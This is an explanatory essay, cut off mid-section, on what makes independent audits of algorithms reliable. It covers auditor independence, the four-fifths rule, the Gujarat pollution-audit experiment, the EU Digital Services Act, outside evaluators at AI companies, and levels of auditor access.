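# Independent third-party algorithmic audits: what makes their findings reliable and able to bring about change

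## What a third-party audit is and how it is meant to hold companies to account

An algorithmic audit is a systematic evaluation of a computer system that makes or informs decisions, such as one that sorts job applicants, analyses faces, sets credit limits or ranks what people see online. Auditors usually judge the system against criteria fixed in advance. These often concern fairness, for instance whether a hiring tool passes over women more often than men, but auditors also check security, legal compliance and whether a developer's claims are true. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) compares algorithmic auditing with car regulation in the United States, where the highway safety agency tests vehicles against federal standards, the environmental agency checks the fuel economy figures that manufacturers must disclose, and outside auditors check the claims manufacturers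 make to win customers.

The word "audit" covers very different exercises. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involves algorithmic audits or bears directly on them, anonymously surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten industry leaders. They concluded that audits "remain poorly defined". They worried that without shared definitions, outsiders struggle to verify a company's claim that its product has been audited, and that the claim could make bias worse by hiding it. Critics use the term "audit washing" for using a weak or narrow audit to make a system appear fair.

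### First-, second- and third-party audits

The common labels for audits describe the auditor's relation to the system. In a first-party audit, a company examines its own system. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) cites banks' evaluations of their models under a supervisory letter from the US Federal Reserve as an example of internal auditing. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier's system. For example, an employer that licenses a résumé-screening tool might run last year's applicants through it before relying on it. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no part in building, selling or using the system. A well-known case is Gender Shades, the 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial facial-analysis products.

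Writers disagree about whether an auditor paid by the company it audits still counts as a third party. Cen and Alur say it does not. They call a hired outsider an "external" auditor and keep "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the organisation did not hire. Lam and colleagues accept an auditor as independent if it has no contract with the auditee (the company or agency whose system is under audit), or if the auditee pays but there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Lam and all the co-authors have ties to BABL AI, a firm that performs such audits, so they have a stake in whether paid auditors count as independent. They are stricter than Cen and Alur about access. A journalist who probes a system from outside may expose real flaws, but in their view has not conducted an audit in the conventional sense.

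Under the wider usage, a third party is any outsider with no part in building, selling or using the system. This definition usefully separates the auditor's role from its independence, which is freedom from the auditee's influence over appointment, pay, scope, evidence and publication. A third party may have a great deal of independence or very little.

An audit also differs from a risk or impact assessment. Lam and colleagues argue that an audit has to end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, so that readers can act on it, whereas an impact assessment may produce an open-ended list of things that could go wrong.

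### Who sets the audit in motion

Some outside auditors start an audit on their own initiative, without asking permission. They choose the system, the question and the date of publication, but often see no more of the system than an ordinary customer would. A company that commissions an audit can give the auditor much more access, including to its data, its staff and the model itself, but the contract then sets the scope and often what must stay secret. According to Lam and colleagues, most auditing efforts publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because of a confidentiality agreement with the client. They argue that this leaves auditing "toothless", since neither public pressure nor a regulator gives the company a reason to change.

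Under a legal mandate, a legislature decides which systems need an audit, how often, and what happens to a company that skips one. According to Cen and Alur's survey of such laws, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year or face fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Not every mandate requires an outside auditor. The EU's AI Act leaves some assessments of high-risk systems to the provider and assigns others to an outside body, depending on whether agreed technical standards exist. Canada's federal institutions assess their own automated decisions with a questionnaire of 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation. A mandatory audit can also be a commissioned one, as under New York City's Local Law 144, which relies on hired independent auditors for its yearly bias audits of automated hiring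 tools.

### Accountability and its forum

Advocates of all these arrangements promise accountability, a word that can mean almost any form of good conduct. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens on European public bodies, defines it narrowly enough that one can check whether it is present. Under this definition, accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

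Account-giving usually has three stages: the actor tells the forum what it did and why, the forum questions the information or the conduct, and the forum passes judgment. Bovens holds that the actor must also face possible consequences, even if none are imposed, because otherwise it is only providing information. Consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they may come from someone other than the forum. For example, ombudsmen and public audit offices expose waste and suggest improvements but usually cannot enforce them, so parliament has to press the minister, who presses the agency.

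When the scheme is applied to companies, the audited company is the actor. The auditor, like a public audit office, supplies information that the company might never have offered, but someone else has to hold the company to account. Who that is depends on where the report goes.

If the auditor publishes the report, the forum is the public, which in practice means the journalists, customers, campaigners, legislators and lawyers who take an interest. They can judge the company harshly and take their business elsewhere, but most of them cannot compel it to answer a question. Bovens was unsure whether this "social" accountability counts as accountability, since the forum has no clear boundaries and often lacks the means to judge and punish. One of his examples suggests that publication can still work, because the expectation of being judged can change behaviour even when few people act on a report.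 School inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain put their reports on individual schools online. There was little evidence that many parents used them to change schools or complain, but principals increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

If the report goes to a regulator instead, the regulator is the forum that the company answers to. It may have the power to demand documents, ask questions and impose fines, so the company's obligation is formal. The weakness is that this relies on a single reader. When the filing is confidential, the public cannot tell whether the regulator disagreed with the report, did nothing about it or never opened it. A law can use both forums by requiring a public summary and giving the regulator enforcement powers.

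Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", which closely fits hiring tools. A vendor builds the model, an employer chooses the cut-off score, and a recruiter makes the final choice. When a disparity appears, the vendor can blame the employer's settings, and the employer can blame the vendor's model. If an audit does not establish whose conduct produced the disparity, its forum cannot tell whom to question.

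### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

In audits of hiring tools, the information that reaches the forum is commonly a ratio. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that a screening tool recommends 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the system selects: 0.50 for men and 0.40 for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, which for women gives

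0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

The figure has a legal history in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. The guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting adverse impact, which is a difference in selection rates large enough, and unlikely enough to be chance, to call for scrutiny. Under the version in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination (EEOC (2024)), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact and generally do not regard a ratio above it as such evidence. The ratio in the example is exactly four-fifths, a case the text does not cover. One woman fewer would lower the ratio to 0.78, and one more would raise it to 0.82.

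The guidelines never made the threshold decisive. A smaller difference may still amount to adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged applicants from one group. A larger difference may not amount to adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and could be due to chance, or if a special recruiting drive has made the applicant pool unusual. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap of ten percentage points in either direction would occur about one time in six even if the tool favoured neither sex. With 1,000 in each group, such a gap would almost never occur by chance, although the ratio would still be 0.8.

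A low ratio also does not settle whether an employer has broken the law. Under the guidelines, the employer can defend a procedure that has adverse impact by validating it, that is, by producing evidence that it predicts or reflects job performance. Agencies look first at the whole selection process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually do not examine its parts. They could therefore miss a screening tool that disadvantages women if later interviews made up the difference, whereas an audit of the tool alone would detect the disadvantage.

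Error rates, unlike selection rates, take into account who deserved to be selected. The false positive rate is the share of people who do not meet the standard but whom the system passes, and the false negative rate is the share of people who meet it but whom the system rejects. To calculate either, an auditor has to know whether each person meets the standard, which is hard to find out for job applicants because most of them never get to do the job.

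### The steps between an audit and its effect

For an audit to change anything, several things have to go right in turn:

1. The auditor is free to report what it finds.
2. It has enough access to the system to find it.
3. Its measure suits the decision at issue.
4. It has enough data to tell a real disparity from chance.
5. The result is still true of the system in use when somebody reads it.
6. The people who need the report can understand it.
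7. One of them is able to act.

Even if a screening tool does disadvantage women, an audit may fail to show it or to bring about change. If the contract lets the vendor veto publication, the finding may never become public. If the vendor picks the records, it can pick a month in which men and women happened to be selected at similar rates. The auditor might compare selection rates only among applicants who reached the final round, even though the tool disadvantaged women in the first. The records might cover only twenty women, too few to distinguish the gap from chance. The vendor might retrain the model a month after the audit, so that the findings describe a product nobody uses any more. The auditor might put the ratio of selection rates in an appendix without explaining which group it concerns. Or the report might be clear, correct and current, but go to an official with no power to act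 on it.

Any one of these is enough because strength at one step seldom makes up for weakness at another. For example, collecting more data with an unsuitable measure only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Modest risks also add up quickly. If each of the seven steps had, for illustration, a 90% chance of holding, independently of the rest, all seven would hold only about 48% of the time (0.9^7). Real steps are not independent, though. A client that controls the auditor's pay, for instance, may well control the evidence too.

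Failures early in the sequence are harder to see than late ones. A report of "no disparity found" reads much the same whether the tool is fair, the sample was tiny or the vendor chose the records, so readers need to check how the auditor reached that result before relying on it. When nobody acts on a sound, public finding, the inaction is visible. Outsiders can also repair some failures. Another analyst can apply a better measure if the auditor releases its data, and another authority may step in if the first declines to act.

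In the United States, a low impact ratio got much of its force from disparate-impact liability, the doctrine under which an employer can be liable for unequal outcomes without proof of intent. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on the subject are unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. The opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), also calls the EEOC's regulations on validation studies unlawful. On the department's reading, a claimant must show that a specific practice caused the unequal outcome and must identify an alternative that would serve the employer equally well with less disparity. An impact ratio may help show the cause, but it doesn't identify an alternative.

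Other agencies have made similar changes. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, cut back its use of disparate impact in August (Appel, 2026, *FTC pares back disparate impact*). It argued that cases without discriminatory intent exceed its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The EEOC itself planned to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and the change taking effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

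*The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that withdrawing an agency's guidelines does not repeal the disparate-impact provision Congress wrote into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Private claimants and state agencies can still sue, and a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of hiring tools or apply their own disparate-impact standards. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.7 today has the same evidence as one who found it in 2024, but federal agencies are much less likely to be willing to use it.

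## Who appoints, pays and oversees the auditor

In most commissioned audits of algorithms, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. Financial auditors, credit-rating agencies and environmental auditors have long worked under the same arrangement, and researchers have measured its effects far better in those fields than in algorithm auditing.

### How a paying client can shape the finding

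A client can get a biased finding from an honest auditor. Suppose that five honest auditors would test a hiring tool in five defensible ways, and that four of the tests would show a disparity between men and women. A vendor that asks all five about their methods before signing a contract can hire the one whose test the tool will pass, and the public will see only that result. Clients who know nothing about methods can choose by reputation instead. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence on audits in other industries and cites studies of vehicle-emissions tests in which owners who could choose a testing station picked lenient ones, and tended not to return to a station that had failed their car.

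An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to soften the report, especially if the client might also buy consulting. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, the energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Many observers believe that the firm's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to the scandal. Familiarity may matter too, since monitors in nearly 17,000 supplier audits were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. However, another study in the review found that the prospect of selling other services did not affect the quality of independent expert reports on takeovers.

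The client can also decide what the auditor examines. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. According to Raji and colleagues, ORCAA reviewed the documentation of only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. A job applicant who heard only that HireVue had undergone an outside audit would probably assume that the auditor had examined much more.

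Finally, the client may control what other people learn. HireVue required readers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could see the audit report. A client that can veto publication can hide unfavorable findings without influencing the auditor. If it commissions four audits and two find a disparity, it can release only the other two. Auditors have little power to resist such terms on their own. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that clients "simply won't hire me" if disclosure is a condition.

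### An experiment on environmental auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that a different arrangement can produce more accurate reports comes from audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

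Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent the results to the regulator. The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurement at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably reporting results for some samples they had not taken.

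The researchers took all 473 plants eligible for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules. The other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
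3. Staff of independent engineering colleges made unannounced "back-checks" on a random 20% of readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places. Half of the back-checks took place within ten days of the audit visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

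Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants that were still under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups.

Under the old rules, the auditors' reports were badly wrong. The legal limit for suspended particulates, an air pollutant, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where a reading is legal but doesn't look suspiciously low. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as within the limit.

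The new rules reduced false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from better firms joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. For particulates, auditors placed 39% of plants just below the limit, while back-checks found 14% in that range.

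About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers had pollution measured again at plants in both groups. Pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This fits the regulator's enforcement pattern, since those plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported truthfully. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70% when a plant exceeded it more than tenfold.

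The average also depends partly on extreme readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimated fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations. They also tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

The experiment introduced all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no randomised comparison isolates its effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still win them business if they were not randomly assigned.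 Raji and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that auditors are more accurate when a common pool pays them, but this attributes the combined effect of all four parts to one of them.

The regulator extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. Software now matches auditors with plants, so neither officials nor auditors choose. J-PAL reports that emissions fell 28% during the experiment for air and water pollutants combined, although air pollution changed little. The case study includes no data on how accurate audits have been since the statewide change.

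### What carries over to algorithms

Auditors of algorithms face the same conflict of interest. A vendor of hiring software can shop for a lenient auditor as easily as a dye works can, and its auditor also wants next year's contract. Back-checks, the remedy used in Gujarat, are harder to transfer. They worked there because the auditor and the college measured the same substance at the same outlet, by the same procedure, against an existing legal limit. If their readings were repeatedly far apart, the auditor was probably at fault.

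Fairness has no measure that everyone accepts. One auditor might compare selection rates and another false negative rates, and they could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Having the second auditor recheck the first one's work would therefore not show whether the first was honest, and paying auditors a bonus for agreeing with the checker would reward them for copying the checker's method.

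A regulator can solve part of this problem by prescribing the calculation. If a rule required impact ratios by sex for everyone who applied in a given year, a second analyst could recompute them from the original records, and any discrepancy would point to an error or a falsification. This would be easier in one respect than checking a factory's smoke emissions, which disperse, because a vendor can preserve the exact model and inputs for a repeat test. The check would catch bad arithmetic and missing records but not a poor choice of measure, since the regulator would have prescribed the same measure for everybody.

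Random assignment also needs a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, all carrying out standard tests. Auditors of algorithms mostly build their own methods, and only 7% of those in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues used a standardised framework and set of tools. New York City's market for audits of hiring tools is so concentrated that a lottery there would have few auditors to choose from. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments longer than a year may work better where an auditor must first learn a client's accounts. Auditors of a large platform would similarly need time to learn its data.

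The fall in pollution, unlike the fall in false reports, also depended on a regulator willing to punish bad results. Better incentives for auditors of hiring tools might produce more accurate impact ratios without giving vendors a reason to change anything.

### Lessons from audits in other fields

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields including company accounts, nursing homes, organic food and children's toys. All of them gave auditors some way to see confidential material, by entering the premises or inspecting records, a right that auditors of AI products often lack. Every system in which the audited company chose and paid a third-party auditor also had a scheme to accredit auditors. Fewer than half of the systems required companies to change auditors periodically. Raji and colleagues conclude that a third-party audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from a company's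 audit of itself if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the auditor's scope and access, and has to do little afterwards.

Their review gives more support to training than to compulsory rotation or stricter licensing. Rotation brings a fresh perspective, and one study found that companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a new audit partner took over. But the outgoing auditor leaves with years of knowledge about the client. Stricter licensing of accountants and dentists generally made no measurable difference to the quality of their work. Food-safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, so auditors can reach different findings for reasons unrelated to who pays them. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent.

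Raji and colleagues propose a national incident reporting system, in which people could complain about harmful algorithms and regulators could use the complaints to decide where to send auditors. The US Food and Drug Administration uses reports of side effects from medicines in this way, and complaints about nursing homes have helped predict the results of later inspections. But complaints are an uneven guide to where problems are. People in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets, and a system that audited hiring tools only after complaints could miss the applicants whom a fairness audit is meant to protect, many of whom would not know that an algorithm had assessed them.

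The second proposal is an audit oversight board modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of listed companies. A board for algorithms would monitor auditors, set standards for their work, discipline those who broke the rules, and decide whether to require rotation or forbid auditors to sell other services to their clients. It might also vet auditors for access to companies' systems, so that access did not depend on the company's goodwill. Certification would be open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics. A regulator or an accrediting body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay it. A register would hold the results of every audit, with at least a summary open to the public or to approved readers.

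Some evidence supports such a board. In one study, auditors whose work the accounting board could inspect produced better audits than auditors whose work it could not inspect. The second group mostly audited foreign companies, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. Another study found that inspections pushed weaker auditors out of the market. The case for the whole package is weaker. The review is selective and mostly American, as its authors acknowledge, and it considers each feature of an audit system separately, though the features may work only in combination.

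### What auditors of algorithms report

The survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues shows that auditors had little power when the field was new. Of the 152 people who answered, 56 had taken part in an audit. Eighty per cent of the auditors had recommended changes that the company never made. Of the 43 who answered a question about unmet needs, 28 had no commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, 23 could not require specific changes before the system went into use, and 16 could not publish a report.

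Few outsiders could have checked these auditors' work. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, seven supplied some documentation and four supplied results. Several cited confidentiality agreements with clients. Yet 82% of respondents wanted the law to require disclosure; about half of these wanted full disclosure and half wanted only key figures disclosed. The auditors that several respondents named as the best in the field had all published at least one audit, so publishing audits evidently does not harm an auditor's reputation among peers.

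Auditors' disclosure and access also varied with their relation to the company. Half of the third-party auditors, meaning here those with no contract with the company, said they always disclosed their results, while about 30% of internal and hired auditors said they disclosed theirs half the time or less. No internal auditor reported lacking necessary data or technical access, but 58% of hired auditors and 50% of third-party auditors did. The survey reached only 16 hired and 11 third-party auditors, so the difference between 58% and 50% means little, but there is no sign that hired auditors had better access.

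Of the respondents, 95% thought the law should require audits, at least of high-stakes systems. Support for accrediting auditors was much weaker, and 75 respondents ranked it last among 13 regulatory options. Critics worry that accreditation could become a rubber stamp or shut out journalists and community groups. Costanza-Chock and colleagues nonetheless recommend that governments consider it, as does *Outsider Oversight*. Raji is an author of both papers, so the two recommendations are not independent. The survey is also a limited guide to today's market, because it dates from before most audit mandates took effect, 90 of the respondents were in the United States, and those who answered may not be typical of auditors.

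### The case for letting the auditee pay

The surveyed auditors ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to take part as their two biggest obstacles. Public agencies have few staff to spare for audits. A bill before Congress in 2022 would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 new posts to oversee automated decisions across the whole economy. If the companies that profit from a system pay for its audits, taxpayers don't have to, and the number of audits can grow with the number of products.

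Another argument for letting companies appoint and pay their auditors is that it can secure their cooperation. Several auditors told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that company lawyers prefer not to know whether a model discriminates, because knowledge might create liability. Without a legal order, such a company may accept an audit only on its own terms. An audit of this kind can also examine a system in depth. In the vendor-funded audit of the hiring company pymetrics, for example, the auditors examined the source code. An auditor who returns every year also learns how a client's data fits together, which a newcomer might need months to work out.

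Reputation may restrain paid auditors to some extent. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also note that in a market with a few large audit firms, each has more to lose from a scandal, but they think recent American history suggests that this is not enough without a regulator.

These are good arguments for charging the auditee, but weaker ones for letting it choose the auditor. Under Gujarat's statewide scheme, plants pay a fixed price for an audit and software selects the auditor. An assigned auditor could also build up expertise if the assignment lasted several years. The need for cooperation is a real obstacle only where audits are voluntary, because a law that requires an audit can also require the company to open its records.

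### Grades of independence

Auditors can be more or less independent, so a yes-or-no label is not very informative. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on three separate scales. The scheme is designed for audits of AI agents, systems that use software tools and act with little supervision, but two of the scales apply to almost any algorithm.

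| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditee reviews itself | Nothing: it is the system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same chain of command | Tampering by the system, but not by its provider, who controls the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee pays | Later tampering, because an outsider has witnessed the records |
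| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access | Fabrication from the start, because secure hardware vouches for the records |

An audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. If an outside firm calculates impact ratios from a spreadsheet that the vendor exported, it might earn a 2 for control but only a 1 for evidence, so the audit gets a 1. Seeing more of the system would not alone raise the grade, because an auditor may read every file a company holds and still be unable to tell whether someone edited them beforehand.

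Authentic records can also mislead if they are incomplete. For example, a log of one month's applicants is not evidence about the other eleven months. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to state, for each important record, whether the collection was complete, which population it came from and what was left out. The scale for control also has a gap. Journalists and academics who test a product uninvited are free of the company's influence but have no enforceable access, so they fit neither grade 2 nor grade 3.

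The third scale concerns auditors that are themselves AI systems. It grades how many components the auditor shares with the audited system, especially the underlying model. Suppose a language model screens résumés and marks applicants down for career breaks, which are more common among mothers. If a second copy of the same model reviews the rejections, it may approve the penalty for the same reason the first copy imposed it. A person who counts how many men and women the tool selected shares no components with it and would get the top grade.

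The cost of shared blind spots is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the probability that an auditor misses a given fault, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the misses of two such auditors. The probability that both miss the fault is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the chance that both auditors miss a fault when their errors are independent, and the second is the extra chance that arises because they tend to miss the same faults. If each auditor misses 10% of faults and their errors are independent, both miss 0.1² = 1%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. At a correlation of 1, both miss the same 10%, so the second auditor finds no faults that the first missed.

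Adding auditors of the same kind helps little. The average judgement of *n* auditors varies by chance as much as that of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, a number that never exceeds two when the correlation *ρ* is 0.5. Ghanem and Al-Bander explain the correlation by supposing that all auditors built on the same components miss certain faults. With the numbers above, these would make up about 5.3% of faults. A hundred auditors sharing a model would miss all of them, whereas two auditors with unrelated errors would together miss only 1% of all faults.

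The correlation of 0.5 is illustrative but plausible. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes, which by the same formula implies a correlation a little above 0.4. Switching to another company's model may therefore not be enough. People also tend to make the same mistakes. In a classic experiment on software reliability, different people wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict, presumably because some inputs are hard for everyone.

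### Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, large platforms choose and pay the auditors who examine them each year. The audits check compliance with the act, which includes duties to assess and reduce the risks that the platforms' services pose to society. *Outsider Oversight* criticised the draft law in 2022 for treating auditors as independent even though the platforms they audited selected and paid them.

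The final law counters several ways a client can influence a finding. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. Its fee cannot depend on the result, and it cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The platform must provide access to data and premises and may not obstruct the work. It must publish the report within three months of receiving it. It can remove confidential passages from the public version, but regulators get the full text. If the opinion is anything other than positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will respond to the auditor's recommendations and justify rejecting any of them.

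A platform can still choose a lenient auditor, and the prospect of ten years of fees gives that auditor a strong incentive to keep the client happy. Gujarat's old scheme failed even though it limited an audit firm to three years with the same plant and threatened to decertify auditors who filed false reports. The comparison is imperfect, since the Gujarat auditors were selling audits for less than honest work would cost, and nobody read the reports closely. The European Commission has investigative powers of its own and can compare an auditor's opinion with what it finds. It could test the auditors more directly by sending a second team, which the platform did not choose, to repeat a random sample of their checks. But many of the act's duties have no numerical limit like Gujarat's 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so two competent teams might disagree about whether a platform had done enough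 to reduce a risk.

Critics have also asked who will decide what such an audit means in practice. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditual auditing firms, the makers of technical standards, share prices and venture capital. It warns that these influences are likely to shape the profession, and urges researchers to intervene before its form is settled. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes contracted consultancies, including the "big four" accounting firms, as second-party auditors, and argues that Europe also needs audits by researchers and civil society. An Article 37 auditor would score 2 on the scale for control, because the law gives it enforceable access but the auditee appoints and pays it.

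### Outside evaluators at AI companies

In late 2026, two leading AI developers admitted outside evaluators on terms that bear on the same question, although these evaluators assess the safety of AI models, not fairness between groups of people. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) sets similar terms for four organisations, including METR, which publish independently,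 although OpenAI can redact confidential information and may ask them to delay publication. Such terms make it harder to suppress unfavourable findings than HireVue's non-disclosure agreement did, but both companies still chose their evaluators. A month before METR's team started, SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff, that some of them had close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it had granted.

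## What the auditor is allowed to see

An auditor may see only an algorithm's decisions, or also the scores behind them, the model's internal workings, its training data, and the records of its use. Each level of access lets the auditor answer a different question about fairness, and companies grant some levels much more readily than others.

### What each level of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access, the most basic level, as designing inputs, sending them to the system and analysing the outputs. This lets the auditor check whether a hiring tool recommends women less often than men from a given set of applicants, or submit the same résumé twice, changing only the applicant's sex, to see whether the recommendation changes. Cen and Alur argue that every audit needs at least this much access. A developer can build many models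 from the same data and design, and some may disadvantage women while others do not, so only tests of the finished model can establish how it behaves.

Many tools produce a score, which a cut-off turns into a yes or no. An auditor who sees only the yes or no can measure the disparity only at the current cut-off. Suppose a tool gives more than 50 points to 90 of 100 men and 88 of 100 women, but more than 80 points to 30 of the men and 15 of the women. The impact ratio is 0.98 at a cut-off of 50 and 0.5 at a cut-off of 80. An auditor who has the scores can calculate both ratios and tell how much of a disparity comes from the employer's choice of cut-off.

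White-box access also lets the auditor see the model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). These help explain why a tool treats groups differently. An auditor might discover that a résumé screener penalises career breaks, then remove the penalty to see how women's scores change. Such analysis is much harder with a large neural network than with a short scoring formula. Grey-box access gives a partial view of the internals.

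Training data can help an auditor work out where a disparity came from. The data may have included few women, or the model may have learned to imitate managers who preferred men. The training procedure also shows what the developer wanted the model to achieve. Around 2017, according to Cen and Alur, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists later found that posts provoking angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the weighting earlier could at least have asked the company to justify it.

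To find out what happened to real applicants, an auditor needs deployment records: who applied, what the tool recommended, which cut-off the employer used, and whether recruiters followed the recommendation. Tests on invented applicants cannot show how many people like them apply. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes such an audit by La Quadrature du Net, a French non-profit. It could not query the family allowance fund's fraud-detection algorithm and had no real cases, so it rebuilt the model and ran invented claimants through it.

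An audit can support a legal case even when the auditor sees only summary records. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits using only tables that counted correct and incorrect predictions for each group. Its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

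Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much deeper access helps an auditor, and whether more queries or computing power can make up for the lack of it. They trained 1,650 small neural networks on synthetic data. Each network makes a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of which marks the person's group. They adjusted the training so that some networks treated the two groups almost alike and others treated them very differently. They defined the fairness gap as the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions.

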